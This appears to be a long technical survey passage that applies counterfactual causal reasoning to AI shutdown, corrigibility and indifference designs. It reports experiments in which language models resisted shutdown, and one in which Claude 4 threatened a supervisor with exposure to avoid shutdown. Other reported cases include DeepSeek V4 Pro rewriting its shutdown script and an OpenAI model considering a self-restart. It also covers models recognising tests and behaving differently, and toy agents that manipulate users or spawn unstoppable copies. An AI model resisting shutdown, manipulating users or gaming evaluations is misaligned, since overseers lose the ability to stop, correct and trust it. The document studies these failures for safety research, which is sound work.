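The argument about physical actions needs an account of what experimenters can do, which *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) provides. It defines a distribution as realizable if experimenters could draw samples from it through some sequence of physical actions, getting a value for every quantity involved from each unit. Realizability differs from identifiability, which means that a quantity can be calculated from other data.

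Shpitser and Pearl mention an algebraic trick that identifies quantities like the rate without a natural request whenever the treatment has only two values. In the original chatbot example, a trial that imposes the request on everyone leads to shutdown in 50% of episodes. The 40% of users who would have asked anyway account for 40 of these 50 points, because in the logs the chatbot always obeys them. The other 10 points must come from the remaining 60% of users, so the shutdown rate among them is 10/60. If users could make several kinds of request, this subtraction would no longer separate the groups. A tester who records what each user was about to send and then delivers something else doesn't need the subtraction.

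Raghavan and Bareinboim's theory rests on one assumption about the physical world, that a unit can pass through each causal mechanism at most once. Even if an antidote reverses the effect of a drug, the patient may have developed a tolerance, so a second trial would in effect test a different patient. In the chatbot example, the unit is an episode, and seeing the chatbot ignore a request changes the user.

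Within this limit, experimenters can still do more than run a standard randomised trial, which replaces a variable's natural value with one imposed value for everything downstream. Raghavan and Bareinboim use the term "counterfactual randomization" for an intervention that keeps the natural value and changes only the input to selected mechanisms. It lets an experimenter record a natural choice while imposing another, or give different values of one variable to different children (the variables it directly affects).

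A constructed example shows how much an agent can gain by taking its natural choice into account. A woman wants to stay within a daily limit on a social media platform that exploits her habits. Each evening she uses it on either her computer or her phone. She keeps to the limit on 65% of days if she follows her inclination and on 70% if she ignores it. If she notes her inclination and then picks the device that works best given that inclination, she reaches 75%. She reaches 80% if she also logs in briefly on a randomly chosen device and takes into account which advertisements appear.

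### The traffic camera

Giving different values to different children is the less familiar technique. Raghavan and Bareinboim illustrate it with an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors worry that it penalises some car colours. Colour (X) might affect the ticket (Y) directly, or indirectly by changing how fast people drive (Z), for example because other drivers react to a red car. To isolate the direct effect, the auditors want to know how often a driver would get a ticket if the car looked red but the driver drove as they would in a blue one. This is a nested claim with the same structure as the one about the chatbot.

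Assigning cars to drivers at random does not answer the question. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, give a reason: unlabelled obstacles on the road may affect how people drive and also show up as artefacts in the video, which affect the AI's decision. Speeding and tickets then share a hidden cause, so cross-world independence is not available. The auditors can edit the video instead:

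1. They take footage of blue cars, recolour the cars red, and record how often the AI issues a ticket.
2. The edit comes after the drive, so each driver's speed is the natural one. For a blue car, this is Z(blue) by consistency.
3. The AI learns the colour only from the pixels, so red pixels affect it exactly as a red car would. The recorded rate is therefore P(Y(red, Z(blue)) = 1 | X = blue).
4. Nothing in the auditors' graph affects both the choice of colour and the driving or the ticket. The rate would thus be the same for other drivers, and the condition X = blue drops out.

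Subtracting the ordinary ticket rate for randomly assigned blue cars, P(Y(blue) = 1), gives the direct effect of colour.

Step 3 matters most. It requires the AI to get all its information about the colour from the pixels. If the AI also used the number plate to look up the registered colour, the edit would change only some of that information.

A tester could do the same with the chatbot. She makes it leave the user alone and waits to see whether the user asks it to stop. Before the chatbot responds, she replaces its record of the conversation with one in which it steered the user, so the user has experienced one value of D1 and the chatbot receives the other. This measures the nested rate, which will be 0% if the chatbot ignores users because it has steered them and 40% if it ignores them because they are easily persuaded. This experiment would also distinguish C1, C2 and C3.

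This doesn't refute Richardson and Robins, whose objection is about experiments on the observed variables. The edited record is a new variable, and the tester must also assume that the chatbot gets information about its earlier steering only from that record. This assumption could fail because a capable model might detect that the user's replies don't fit the edited conversation.

### No variable in two versions

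Raghavan and Bareinboim prove a criterion for which joint distributions are realizable, meaning that experimenters could sample from them if they could intervene separately on every arrow in the graph. For each quantity in a claim, we list the quantity and all its causal ancestors, each in the version the claim requires. The joint distribution of the claim's quantities is realizable exactly when no variable appears on the combined list in two different versions.

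An experiment can't check the joint claim about the chatbot, because the claim needs both S(0) and S(1). Nor can it check, in general, whether the chatbot would have shut down if asked, given that nobody asked and it kept running, because that question involves H and two versions of the shutdown variable, S(0) and the actual S. An experiment can answer the question for the original chatbot only because that chatbot always keeps running when nobody asks, which makes the condition on S redundant.

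Whether an experiment can check a claim can also depend on the causal graph. Suppose that a request reaches both the chatbot and a separate monitoring program through one shared message. We want to know how often two things are both true: the chatbot would stop if the user asked it to, and the monitor would raise an alarm if the user did not ask. No experiment can sample this, because the shared message would have to take two values at once. If the request reached each program by its own route, an experiment could sample it. In the shared case, a tester could still send each program a different message, but this would check a claim about messages, not requests.

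In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) use realizability to decide which actions a learning agent has. Their agent repeatedly picks an intervention and observes a reward, and it can pick counterfactual interventions only where the environment supports them. They warn that a mathematically defined counterfactual "need not be experimentally available".

### Layers between doing and imagining

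Yang and Bareinboim turn these capabilities into two new layers between doing and imagining, the second and third layers of Pearl's hierarchy.

Layer 2.25 covers experiments that record a variable's natural value and send one imposed value to all its children. It contains P(X, Y(x)), the joint distribution of a natural choice and the outcome under an imposed one. Layer 2.5 lets each child receive a different value, so it also contains P(Z(x), Y(x′)), where x and x′ differ. Neither layer contains P(Y(x), Y(x′)), because measuring it would require running Y's mechanism twice. Each layer includes the ones below it.

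The chatbot's four claims fall into four different layers:

| Claim | Needed in one episode | Layer | How a tester could sample it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed rate | S(0) | 2 | Send the request in every episode |
| Rate without a natural request | H and S(0) | 2.25 | Record the user's message, then deliver a request |
| Nested claim | H(D1 = 0) and S(D1 = 1, H = h) | 2.5 | Leave the user alone, but give the chatbot a record of steering |
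| Joint claim | S(0) and S(1) | 3 | No known experiment |

Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2025 paper gives a practical example that needs layer 2.5. A college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for financial aid. It wants to be sure that an applicant who passes the admission screening but fails the aid screening would also have failed the aid screening if they had been of another race. The relevant quantity combines the admission decision under one race with the aid decision under another. The college can sample it by sending each model a copy of the same application with a different name, provided that only the name reveals the applicant's race. In simulations of 1,000 classifiers, nearly half of those trained with ordinary interventional measures of fairness had discrimination above 5%. Classifiers trained on the counterfactual measure almost always met the requirement.

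The layers also show how much of the independent-error assumption is open to testing. Each reading of the graph removes a different number of the 127 free parameters that a model with three binary variables starts with:

| Reading of the graph | Independent of one another | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-world (layer 2.25) | D1, H(d) and S(d, h) | 14 |
| Layer 2.5 | D1, H(d′) and S(d, h), where d′ may differ from d | 22 |
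| Independent errors (layer 3) | D1, both versions of H together, and all four versions of S together | 108 |

The formula for the nested rate needs only the layer 2.5 reading, which adds eight restrictions to the single-world reading. A tester who can edit the chatbot's record could check all eight. The remaining 86 restrictions involve two versions of the same variable, and no known experiment could test them. Yang and Bareinboim recommend using the weakest reading that answers the question. Analysts who assume independent errors assume far more than they need for nested claims such as this one, and for many path-specific effects, which follow an action's influence along some routes but not others.

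SWIGs fit into this scheme at layer 2.25 because splitting a variable sends the same imposed value to all its children, as experiments at that layer do. Yang and Bareinboim show that if all the quantities in a claim appear together on one SWIG, the claim belongs to layer 2.25 or below. The rate without a natural request meets this condition, but the nested claim does not.

The underlying FFRCISTG model is harder to assign to a layer. When every variable is observed, its independence assumptions match those of layer 2.25. But its definitions of consistency and exclusion (the rule that once a variable's direct causes are fixed, no other variable affects it) also apply to combinations such as Y(x) with Y(x′), which no SWIG contains. The model can also include hidden variables, and no experiment can check an independence that involves one. Yang and Bareinboim add that even a SWIG assumes more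 than necessary for a plain imposed rate, because layer 2 assumptions are enough.

### What counterfactual data can settle

Experimenters who can collect data of this kind can also use it to calculate quantities they have not sampled. Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2026 paper gives an algorithm that takes a causal graph, a counterfactual question and a list of available experiments, including counterfactual ones, and returns a formula whenever the graph and the data determine the answer. Earlier algorithms accepted only observational and ordinary experimental data, so they fail on the traffic camera example.

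The same paper proves that no graph makes a question beyond layer 2.5 answerable from data in layer 2.5 or below. At lower layers, a favourable graph can make some questions answerable from data in the layer beneath, which means layer 2 from layer 1, layer 2.25 from layer 2, and layer 2.5 from layer 2.25. No experiment can therefore determine how S(0) and S(1) pair up. Assuming independent errors doesn't help, since it leaves open how two versions of the same variable are related.

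This result applies only when the graph is the sole assumption, so adding a defensible monotonicity assumption can still determine the pairing. The theorem also assumes that every possible combination of values has a positive probability, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that shuts down on 100% of requests. Raghavan and Bareinboim show that when an exact answer can't be determined, counterfactual data can narrow the range of possible answers further than ordinary experiments can, which matters most for claims about single episodes.

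### The part of a model that someone has to choose

An SCM gives an exact answer to every counterfactual question, including those that no data could settle. Part of the answer to those questions must come from the person who wrote the equations. De Lara proposes a way of writing SCMs, the "canonical representation", that keeps this part separate.

He illustrates the problem with a fictitious drug trial. Health after a dose t follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 10 sin(πt/14), which is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5. What would she have scored at dose 6? Three SCMs agree with every result the trial could produce, but their answers differ:

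| How the model links a patient's outcomes at the two doses | Alice's score at dose 6 |
|---|---|
| Patients keep their rank | 6.9 |
| Patients swap ranks, so the worst at one dose do best at the other | 12.6 |
| Outcomes at nearby doses are similar but not tied (correlation about 0.6) | About 8.0, give or take 0.8 |

The first model is the mean plus a noise term, one of the most common equations in statistics. Anyone who uses it for counterfactuals assumes, perhaps without noticing, that patients keep their ranks. It is also not obvious how to change this assumption. For example, multiplying the mean by a constant changes the model's predictions for the trial but still preserves ranks.

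In a canonical representation, the noise term is instead a collection of potential outcomes, one for each dose. The analyst first fits the distribution of outcomes at each dose to the experimental data. She then chooses how the outcomes at different doses depend on one another, and can change this choice without affecting the fit. With more variables, the choice must also respect the causal graph. De Lara stresses that the analyst does not estimate this dependence, because there are no data to estimate it from.

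His method assumes an SCM with independent errors and separates the remaining parameters into those that experiments can determine and those they can't. For the graph of D1, H and S, independent errors leave 19 parameters free. Experiments can determine seven of them: one for how often the chatbot steers, two for how often users ask, and four for how often the chatbot shuts down. The analyst chooses the other 12, which describe how the versions of H pair up with each other and how the versions of S do.

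A tester who has saved a chatbot's complete state, including its random numbers, can run the same response twice, once with a shutdown request and once without, and see both outcomes. She can't restore the user's state, so this comparison covers only the chatbot's own response. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and shuts down if the number is below 0.6 with a request, or below 0.4 without one. Rerunning each draw both ways produces the table for chatbot A, in which a request never keeps the chatbot running when it would otherwise have shut down.

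If a programmer changes the second rule so that, without a request, the chatbot shuts down when the number is 0.6 or higher, it still shuts down in 60% of episodes with a request and 40% of those without. Users would notice no difference, but in 40% of draws, a request would now keep the chatbot running when it would otherwise have shut down. The rerun test gives a definite answer in both cases, but the answer depends on how the program reuses its random numbers, so a developer could get the better-looking table by changing one line of code.

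## An agent that shuts down when asked

Carey and Everitt built their chatbot model to define what keeps a user in control of an agent. They call a policy beneficial if the user's expected utility is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives equations for the simplest version. Half of users value the conversation. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate them, those users let it continue and the others ask it to stop. Manipulation reverses both responses. The user's utility is 1 if the chatbot keeps running for someone who values the conversation, −1 if it keeps running for someone who doesn't, and 0 if it shuts down.

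The respect-obey policy has an expected utility of one half. So does manipulate-invert, because inverting a reversed request restores the original one. A definition of control therefore has to include more than expected utility.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent shuts down whenever someone imposes the request.
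- Vigilance: the user asks for shutdown whenever the expected outcome is otherwise worse than shutdown. In symbols, if E[U | a] < E[U(S = 0) | a], then H = 0. Here a is the information available to the user, and U(S = 0) is the user's utility if the agent shut down. The policy must ensure vigilance with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U(S = 0)] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the user no worse off than the neutral level.

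Obedience is not enough, because a deceived user may never ask the agent to shut down. A vigilant user asks whenever shutdown is necessary, and may also ask when it is not. Caution prevents the agent from making itself so indispensable that even a well-informed user is afraid to stop it.

The term E[U | a] refers to what will follow under the agent's real policy. Under manipulate-invert, manipulated users who dislike the conversation don't ask the chatbot to shut down, but it does so anyway, so oddly they still count as vigilant. The policy fails only on obedience.

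The proof that the three conditions make an agent beneficial is short:

1. Divide the user's possible information into two groups. In the "bad" group, the expected outcome is worse than shutdown. In the other group, it is at least as good.
2. In the bad group, a vigilant user asks for shutdown.
3. An obedient agent shuts down when someone imposes the request. By consistency, it also shuts down when the user makes the same request unprompted. The outcome in the bad group is then simply the outcome of shutdown.
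4. The user therefore does at least as well as under shutdown in both groups, so E[U] ≥ E[U(S = 0)]. Caution makes the right-hand side at least zero.

Step 3 also implies that the bad group is empty, since an outcome cannot be both worse than shutdown and equal to it. So if the agent is obedient and the user is vigilant, the user's prospects are never worse than they would be under shutdown.

### Averages from two worlds

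Obedience depends only on S(0), and caution only on U(S = 0). Vigilance compares the actual world with one in which the agent shuts down, but it compares only average utilities, so it doesn't depend on how U and U(S = 0) are related within an episode. The user's information and request come before the shutdown, so they are the same in both worlds. If utility were observable, a tester could leave the agent alone in some episodes, shut it down in others, and compare average utility among users with the same information.

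All three conditions are thus single-world claims and can be expressed in all four languages. Expressing them with SWIGs takes two graphs. One splits H and contains S(0), and the other splits S and contains U(S = 0) along with the user's information and request. The proof's only additional assumption is consistency.

An agent that is beneficial on average can still harm some users. "This user would have been better off if the agent had shut down" is a cross-world claim, because it compares U with U(S = 0) in one episode. Shutdown instructability is not defined in terms of such claims and does not determine whether they are true.

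### Users who change their minds

Carey and Everitt also define "shutdown alignment", which requires an agent to shut down whenever the expected outcome would otherwise be worse, whether or not the user asks. Shutdown alignment and caution together guarantee benefit without constant supervision. Manipulate-invert is shutdown aligned because it shuts down for exactly the users who dislike the conversation.

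The weakness of alignment appears when users' wishes change. Suppose users come to want only for the chatbot to do as they say. Manipulate-invert does the opposite of every request, so its expected utility falls to −1, while shutting down would give 0. Respect-obey does not do worse than shutting down.

Alexander Turner calls an agent that passes this kind of test "non-obstructive". In Carey and Everitt's version, an analyst replaces the equation for U to represent new values and the equation for H to represent the behaviour that goes with them. The agent is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one, the user can expect to do at least as well as under shutdown. Their theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance. A policy is non-obstructive for all of these changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

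The theorem covers only changes that preserve the user's vigilance, because a user who stops paying attention can come to harm even with an obedient agent. Under Carey and Everitt's Definition 13, a change preserves vigilance if every draw of the exogenous variables that made the user vigilant before the change also does so after it.

This is a cross-world condition because it compares the same episode under two sets of equations. Like monotonicity, it allows the change to make a careless user vigilant, but never the reverse. The rates of vigilance before and after the change are not enough to establish it. If users are vigilant in 80% of episodes before the change and 90% after it, the change may have made nobody careless, or it may have caused a lapse in up to 10% of episodes. The ambiguity comes from chance factors in the user's decision, such as a moment of distraction. The user's information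 is the same in both worlds, because the change affects only the request and what follows it.

Potential outcomes and SCMs can express the condition, as can a twin network that uses the old equations in one copy and the new equations in the other. A SWIG cannot, because it would have to show vigilance before and after the change on one graph.

If vigilance was certain before the change, the difficulty disappears. Every draw with positive probability then made the user vigilant, so the condition reduces to P(vigilant after the change) = 1, which is a single-world claim. This covers most of the theorem's proof:

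- If the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance, the condition is single-world from the start. The user remains vigilant after the change. The agent remains obedient, because do(H = 0) overrides the user's new behaviour and the new utility comes after the shutdown. The earlier proof then shows that the user does at least as well as under shutdown.
- If the agent ensures vigilance but is disobedient, the condition is again single-world. The proof takes a situation in which the agent might ignore a request, has the user make one there, and attaches a large cost to being ignored.
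- If the agent does not ensure vigilance, the pairing of episodes could matter. The proof avoids this by leaving the user's behaviour alone and adding a large cost to running on in situations where the user should have asked. The user is then vigilant in exactly the same episodes as before, which follows from the equations and needs no data.

The theorem therefore holds no matter how the two worlds are paired. The pairing matters only when non-obstruction is checked directly for an agent whose users sometimes lapse, because separate experiments cannot determine which changes count. Testing obedience and vigilance instead avoids this problem.

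### Requests that nobody made

Suppose users ask an agent to stop in 10% of episodes, and it shuts down in 99% of those. When testers make the request in every episode, it shuts down in 95%. How often would the agent have shut down, if asked, in the episodes where users weren't going to ask?

Consistency allows the same subtraction as for the original chatbot, here for 1,000 episodes:

| | Episodes | Would shut down if asked |
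|---|---|---|
| User was going to ask | 100 | 99 |
| User was not going to ask | 900 | 851 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 |

In symbols, P(S(0) = 0 | H = 1) = (0.95 − 0.1 × 0.99) / 0.9, or about 94.6%. The agent would ignore 5.4% of these requests, more than five times the rate in the logs.

With a rate of exactly 1, there would be nothing to calculate, because no subgroup of episodes could contain a failure.

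The benefit proof also needs this certainty, because any failures might occur in the episodes where they do the most harm. Suppose that each of the 900 episodes without a request is worth 1 to the user, each shutdown is worth 0, and the one episode in which the agent ignores a natural request is worth −1,000. The average utility over these 1,000 episodes is then −0.1, even though the user is vigilant, the agent is cautious and 99% of natural requests succeed.

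### Shutdown tests on language models

Most shutdown experiments measure something close to obedience. In the math-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, three models from 2025 resisted shutdown in at least 88% of runs, but resistance depended heavily on the instructions. Thorstad reports that a prompt telling models to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over every other one. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem. Explaining that a more capable system would replace them had the same effect. Some of the original resistance may therefore reflect confusion about what the request required.

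*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of tasks. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). It inserted a shutdown request at ten points in each recording, in six different wordings, giving 63,000 trials. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature proving that the request came from its operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

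Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In 61% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model had already checked the signature and received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models tried to finish or submit their work before shutting down.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without signatures, and separately hid shutdown requests in files that the models read during a task. For a hidden request, stopping is the mistake. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

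| Model | Non-compliance with signatures | Non-compliance without signatures | Stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

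It is hard to give a single obedience rate because "H = 0" could stand for a signed request, an unsigned one or a line in a data file, and each gives a different S(0). The rate also depends on the wording. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, while cancelling the task produced only 0.3% non-compliance across all seven models.

How an agent is shut down also affects the result. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but did not review or revise its findings. In tests without added guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). Biyani and colleagues' highest figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro with signatures was 8.5%, but their models had no access to a shutdown script.

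No number of trials can establish a probability of exactly 1. Four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat trials. If the trials were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the trials came from 50 sessions, with 60 trials each. If the outcome depended entirely on the session, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 6% of sessions.

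Another problem is that the SWE-chat recordings contain the work of other agents, so the model under test did not choose the earlier actions, D1. A model that ignores only users it has manipulated itself could therefore pass every trial.

### Vigilance and the user's utility

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulates its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant. Such an agent could be obedient without ensuring that its user is vigilant, and few experiments address this. In one that does, Lynch and colleagues had Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat was an attempt to influence the request, but whether a user is vigilant also depends on whether shutdown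 would have been better for them.

That depends on U, which logs do not record. Testers can ask users how satisfied they are or measure how much work they complete, but a chatbot that shapes its users' opinions may also influence their answers. Caution also depends on U, as well as on which outcome the analyst treats as neutral. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to their three conditions, but concede that applying it directly would require knowing the user's utility function. A developer who knew that function could train an agent to maximise it instead.

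### What counts as shutting down

In Carey and Everitt's model, S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. Tests usually observe less. Biyani and colleagues, for example, record whether a model chooses to stop (D2), and note that this does not establish that a process has shut down for good. Conversely, the program surrounding a model can guarantee S = 0 by cutting the model off, whatever the model chooses. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's resistance takes effect only when that program executes its output.

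*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an incident at OpenAI. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key and moved its work to the new environment. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not consider this misaligned, but said that such preparations could make other incidents more serious. This incident is harder to classify because the agent shut down if S refers to the instance, but kept running if S refers to the work.

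Stopping is not enough for some systems. Carey and Everitt mention an agent in charge of an electricity network, which could be dangerous to switch off abruptly. They suggest that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for operators to be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as halt them. Testers must choose among these definitions of shutdown before an obedience rate has a definite meaning, and a stricter definition will generally give a lower rate.

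### Agents that recognise a test

The 94.6% figure is based on the assumption that a tester's request has the same effect as a user's. This assumption fails if the agent behaves differently because it recognises a test. Let R = 1 if the agent takes the episode for a test and R = 0 if it doesn't. S(0) then stands for two different outcomes, S(H = 0, R = 1) and S(H = 0, R = 0), and a model that treats them as one violates consistency.

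The error can be large. Suppose the agent recognises 60% of the test episodes and always obeys in them. If it obeys in 95% of all test episodes, it obeys in 87.5% of the ones it doesn't recognise. Its rate in real use is also 87.5%, provided the two groups of episodes are otherwise alike and the agent never mistakes real use for a test. For episodes in which nobody was going to ask, the rate is then (0.875 − 0.099) / 0.9, or about 86%.

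Models can often tell tests from real use. In one test of political sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models to classify 746 transcripts. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction in the internal activations of all six models it examined.

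A shutdown request can reveal that an agent is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. For SWE-chat, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the shutdown exchange to 0.79 with it. But transcripts of real use in their reference collection averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more like tests than real use did. Both benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the request.

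Recognising a test breaks consistency only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

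Testers with access to a model's internals may be able to set R themselves. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This approximates do(R = 0). The method worked on a model whose behaviour was known to differ between the two settings, but it is less clear how testers would confirm success on a model when they don't know what difference to look for.

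Testers can also use logs to check whether an agent treats tests differently from real requests. In the worked example, the agent ignores a real request in one episode in 1,000. Under consistency, it would also ignore an imposed request in that episode, so the rate at which it shuts down under imposed requests cannot exceed 99.9%. If the agent passed all of several thousand independent tests on comparable episodes, testers would have evidence that it treats tests differently. This check requires the rate at which agents ignore requests in real use, but according to *The Law of Stop*, no such rates exist.

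## An agent that is indifferent to the shutdown request

An agent that gets more reward by continuing to run has a reason to resist shutdown, even if it has obeyed in every test so far. Two designs from the 2010s are meant to remove that reason by changing what the agent maximises. Both use the reward the agent would get if nobody asked it to stop. Utility indifference calculates this reward from episodes in which nobody asks, while causal indifference calculates it by intervening so that no request occurs.

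### Compensation for a shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI planning to defect would also plan to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. The AI then has no reason to spend effort controlling the detonator, and the designers don't need to understand the rest of the utility function.

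*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to a shutdown button. In the notation of the chatbot example, the agent takes a first action D1, sees whether the user asks it to stop (H = 0) or not (H = 1), and then responds. It has a normal reward, R_N, and a shutdown reward, R_S, which is higher if it shuts down. The obvious objective uses R_N when the user doesn't ask and R_S when the user does. But if R_S is too low, the agent will choose an otherwise worse first action to prevent a request. If R_S is too high, it will do the same to provoke one, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

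Utility indifference balances the two cases by adding a compensating term to R_S. For a first action d, the term is:

f(d) = E[R_N | H = 1; d] − E[R_S | H = 0; d]

The agent's expected total is then:

P(H = 1; d) × E[R_N | H = 1; d] + P(H = 0; d) × (E[R_S | H = 0; d] + f(d)) = E[R_N | H = 1; d]

The probability of a request has dropped out, so the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that no request would come. If one does come, f(d) is already fixed and the agent can improve its total only by raising R_S, so it shuts down if it still can.

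### Imposing the request

Causal indifference replaces the conditions with interventions. The agent maximises:

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

*Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) shows how a hidden random device could approximate this objective. The device has a tiny chance of blocking the button and an equally tiny chance of pressing it. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent earns R_N only if the device blocks the button and R_S only if the device presses it. The agent can see whether the button goes down, but not what the device did. It gains nothing by pushing or guarding the button, because the device controls the button in every episode where the agent can earn reward. It does benefit from gathering resources early and delaying important decisions until it sees whether the button goes down.

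*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a similar device for a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to customers it takes to be adults, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. A human checks the ID of a random 1% of customers. The robot would earn about 0.50 per customer by handing out wristbands honestly, but 0.99 by giving them to everyone. The remedy is to count only drinks served to customers whom the human checks, with a positive reward for adults and a negative one for teenagers. Wristbands then have no effect on the drinks reward, and the robot hands them out honestly.

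### Where the two objectives disagree

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are talkative and stay for 10 minutes, while the other half are brief and stay for 2. R_N is the length of the conversation in minutes. R_S is 0 if the chatbot shuts down and −20 if it keeps running. The chatbot has four possible first actions:

- Leave users alone. Half of each group then ask it to stop.
- Annoy users. This shortens every conversation by a minute. All the brief users ask it to stop, and none of the talkative ones do.
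- Set up a copy in another window. This adds a minute to every conversation, but the copy ignores requests to stop. Half of each group ask.
- Inform users about a risk of continuing. This takes a minute away from the conversation that counts, and 80% of each group then ask.

| First action | R_N given H = 1 | R_N under do(H = 1) | R_S under do(H = 0) | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave users alone | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
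| Annoy users | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Set up a copy | 7 | 7 | −20 | −13 |
| Inform users | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The chatbot annoys its users under utility indifference because it maximises the first column of numbers. Under causal indifference, it maximises the last column, so it leaves them alone.

Annoying users only changes which of them ask, so that those who don't ask are all talkative. It doesn't make anyone talk for longer. The compensating term then gives the chatbot 9 for each brief user who asks, although that user would have stayed for only one more minute. Soares and colleagues give an example in which an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent raises its expected score from 5 to 10 by building a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. They call this "managing the news" and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might prevent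 it.

Only causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare to obey, as the example of the copy shows. Under utility indifference, the chatbot loses 20 whenever someone asks it to stop and the copy keeps running, but the compensating term rises to 7 − (−20) = 27 and cancels the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up even a little normal reward to keep its subagents stoppable. Under causal indifference nothing cancels the penalty, and here any penalty above 1 would deter the chatbot from setting up the copy.

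Carey and Everitt's guarantees for the two designs differ in the same way. They assume only that some obedient policy exists for causal indifference, but for utility indifference they have to assume that the agent's preferred first action leaves it able to obey. The guarantee for utility indifference also covers only requests that users actually make, whereas do(H = 0) includes episodes in which no user would have made one.

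Neither design gives the chatbot a reason to inform its users. Neither objective depends on the probability of a request, so the chatbot gains nothing from users asking at the right time and loses the minute it spends informing them. Carey and Everitt therefore have to assume that indifference leaves the user vigilant, which is one of the conditions for shutdown instructability. They also construct a case where it doesn't, in which half of the users would prefer the agent to shut down. Manipulation increases the agent's reward but can stop these users from asking. Agents of both designs manipulate their users and then obey whatever request they get. The users' expected utility is −1/4, which is no better than under shutdown.

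### The request made and the request received

Both objectives are single-world. Utility indifference needs one SWIG, with D1 set to d, which contains the request and both rewards. Causal indifference needs two SWIGs, one with H set to 1 and one with H set to 0, but its objective only adds an average from one to an average from the other. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the two rewards pair up within an episode.

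The usual description of the compensating term sounds like a claim about one episode, because it promises to pay the agent what it would have earned if the user hadn't asked. The formula instead uses the average from other episodes, in which users really didn't ask. A SWIG can represent a closer match to the promise, because it keeps the request the user makes (H) apart from the request the agent receives (h). In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the corresponding pair is the treatment a patient was going to get and the treatment applied. The average reward among users who ask, if the chatbot received no request, is:

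E[R_N(h = 1) | H = 0; d]

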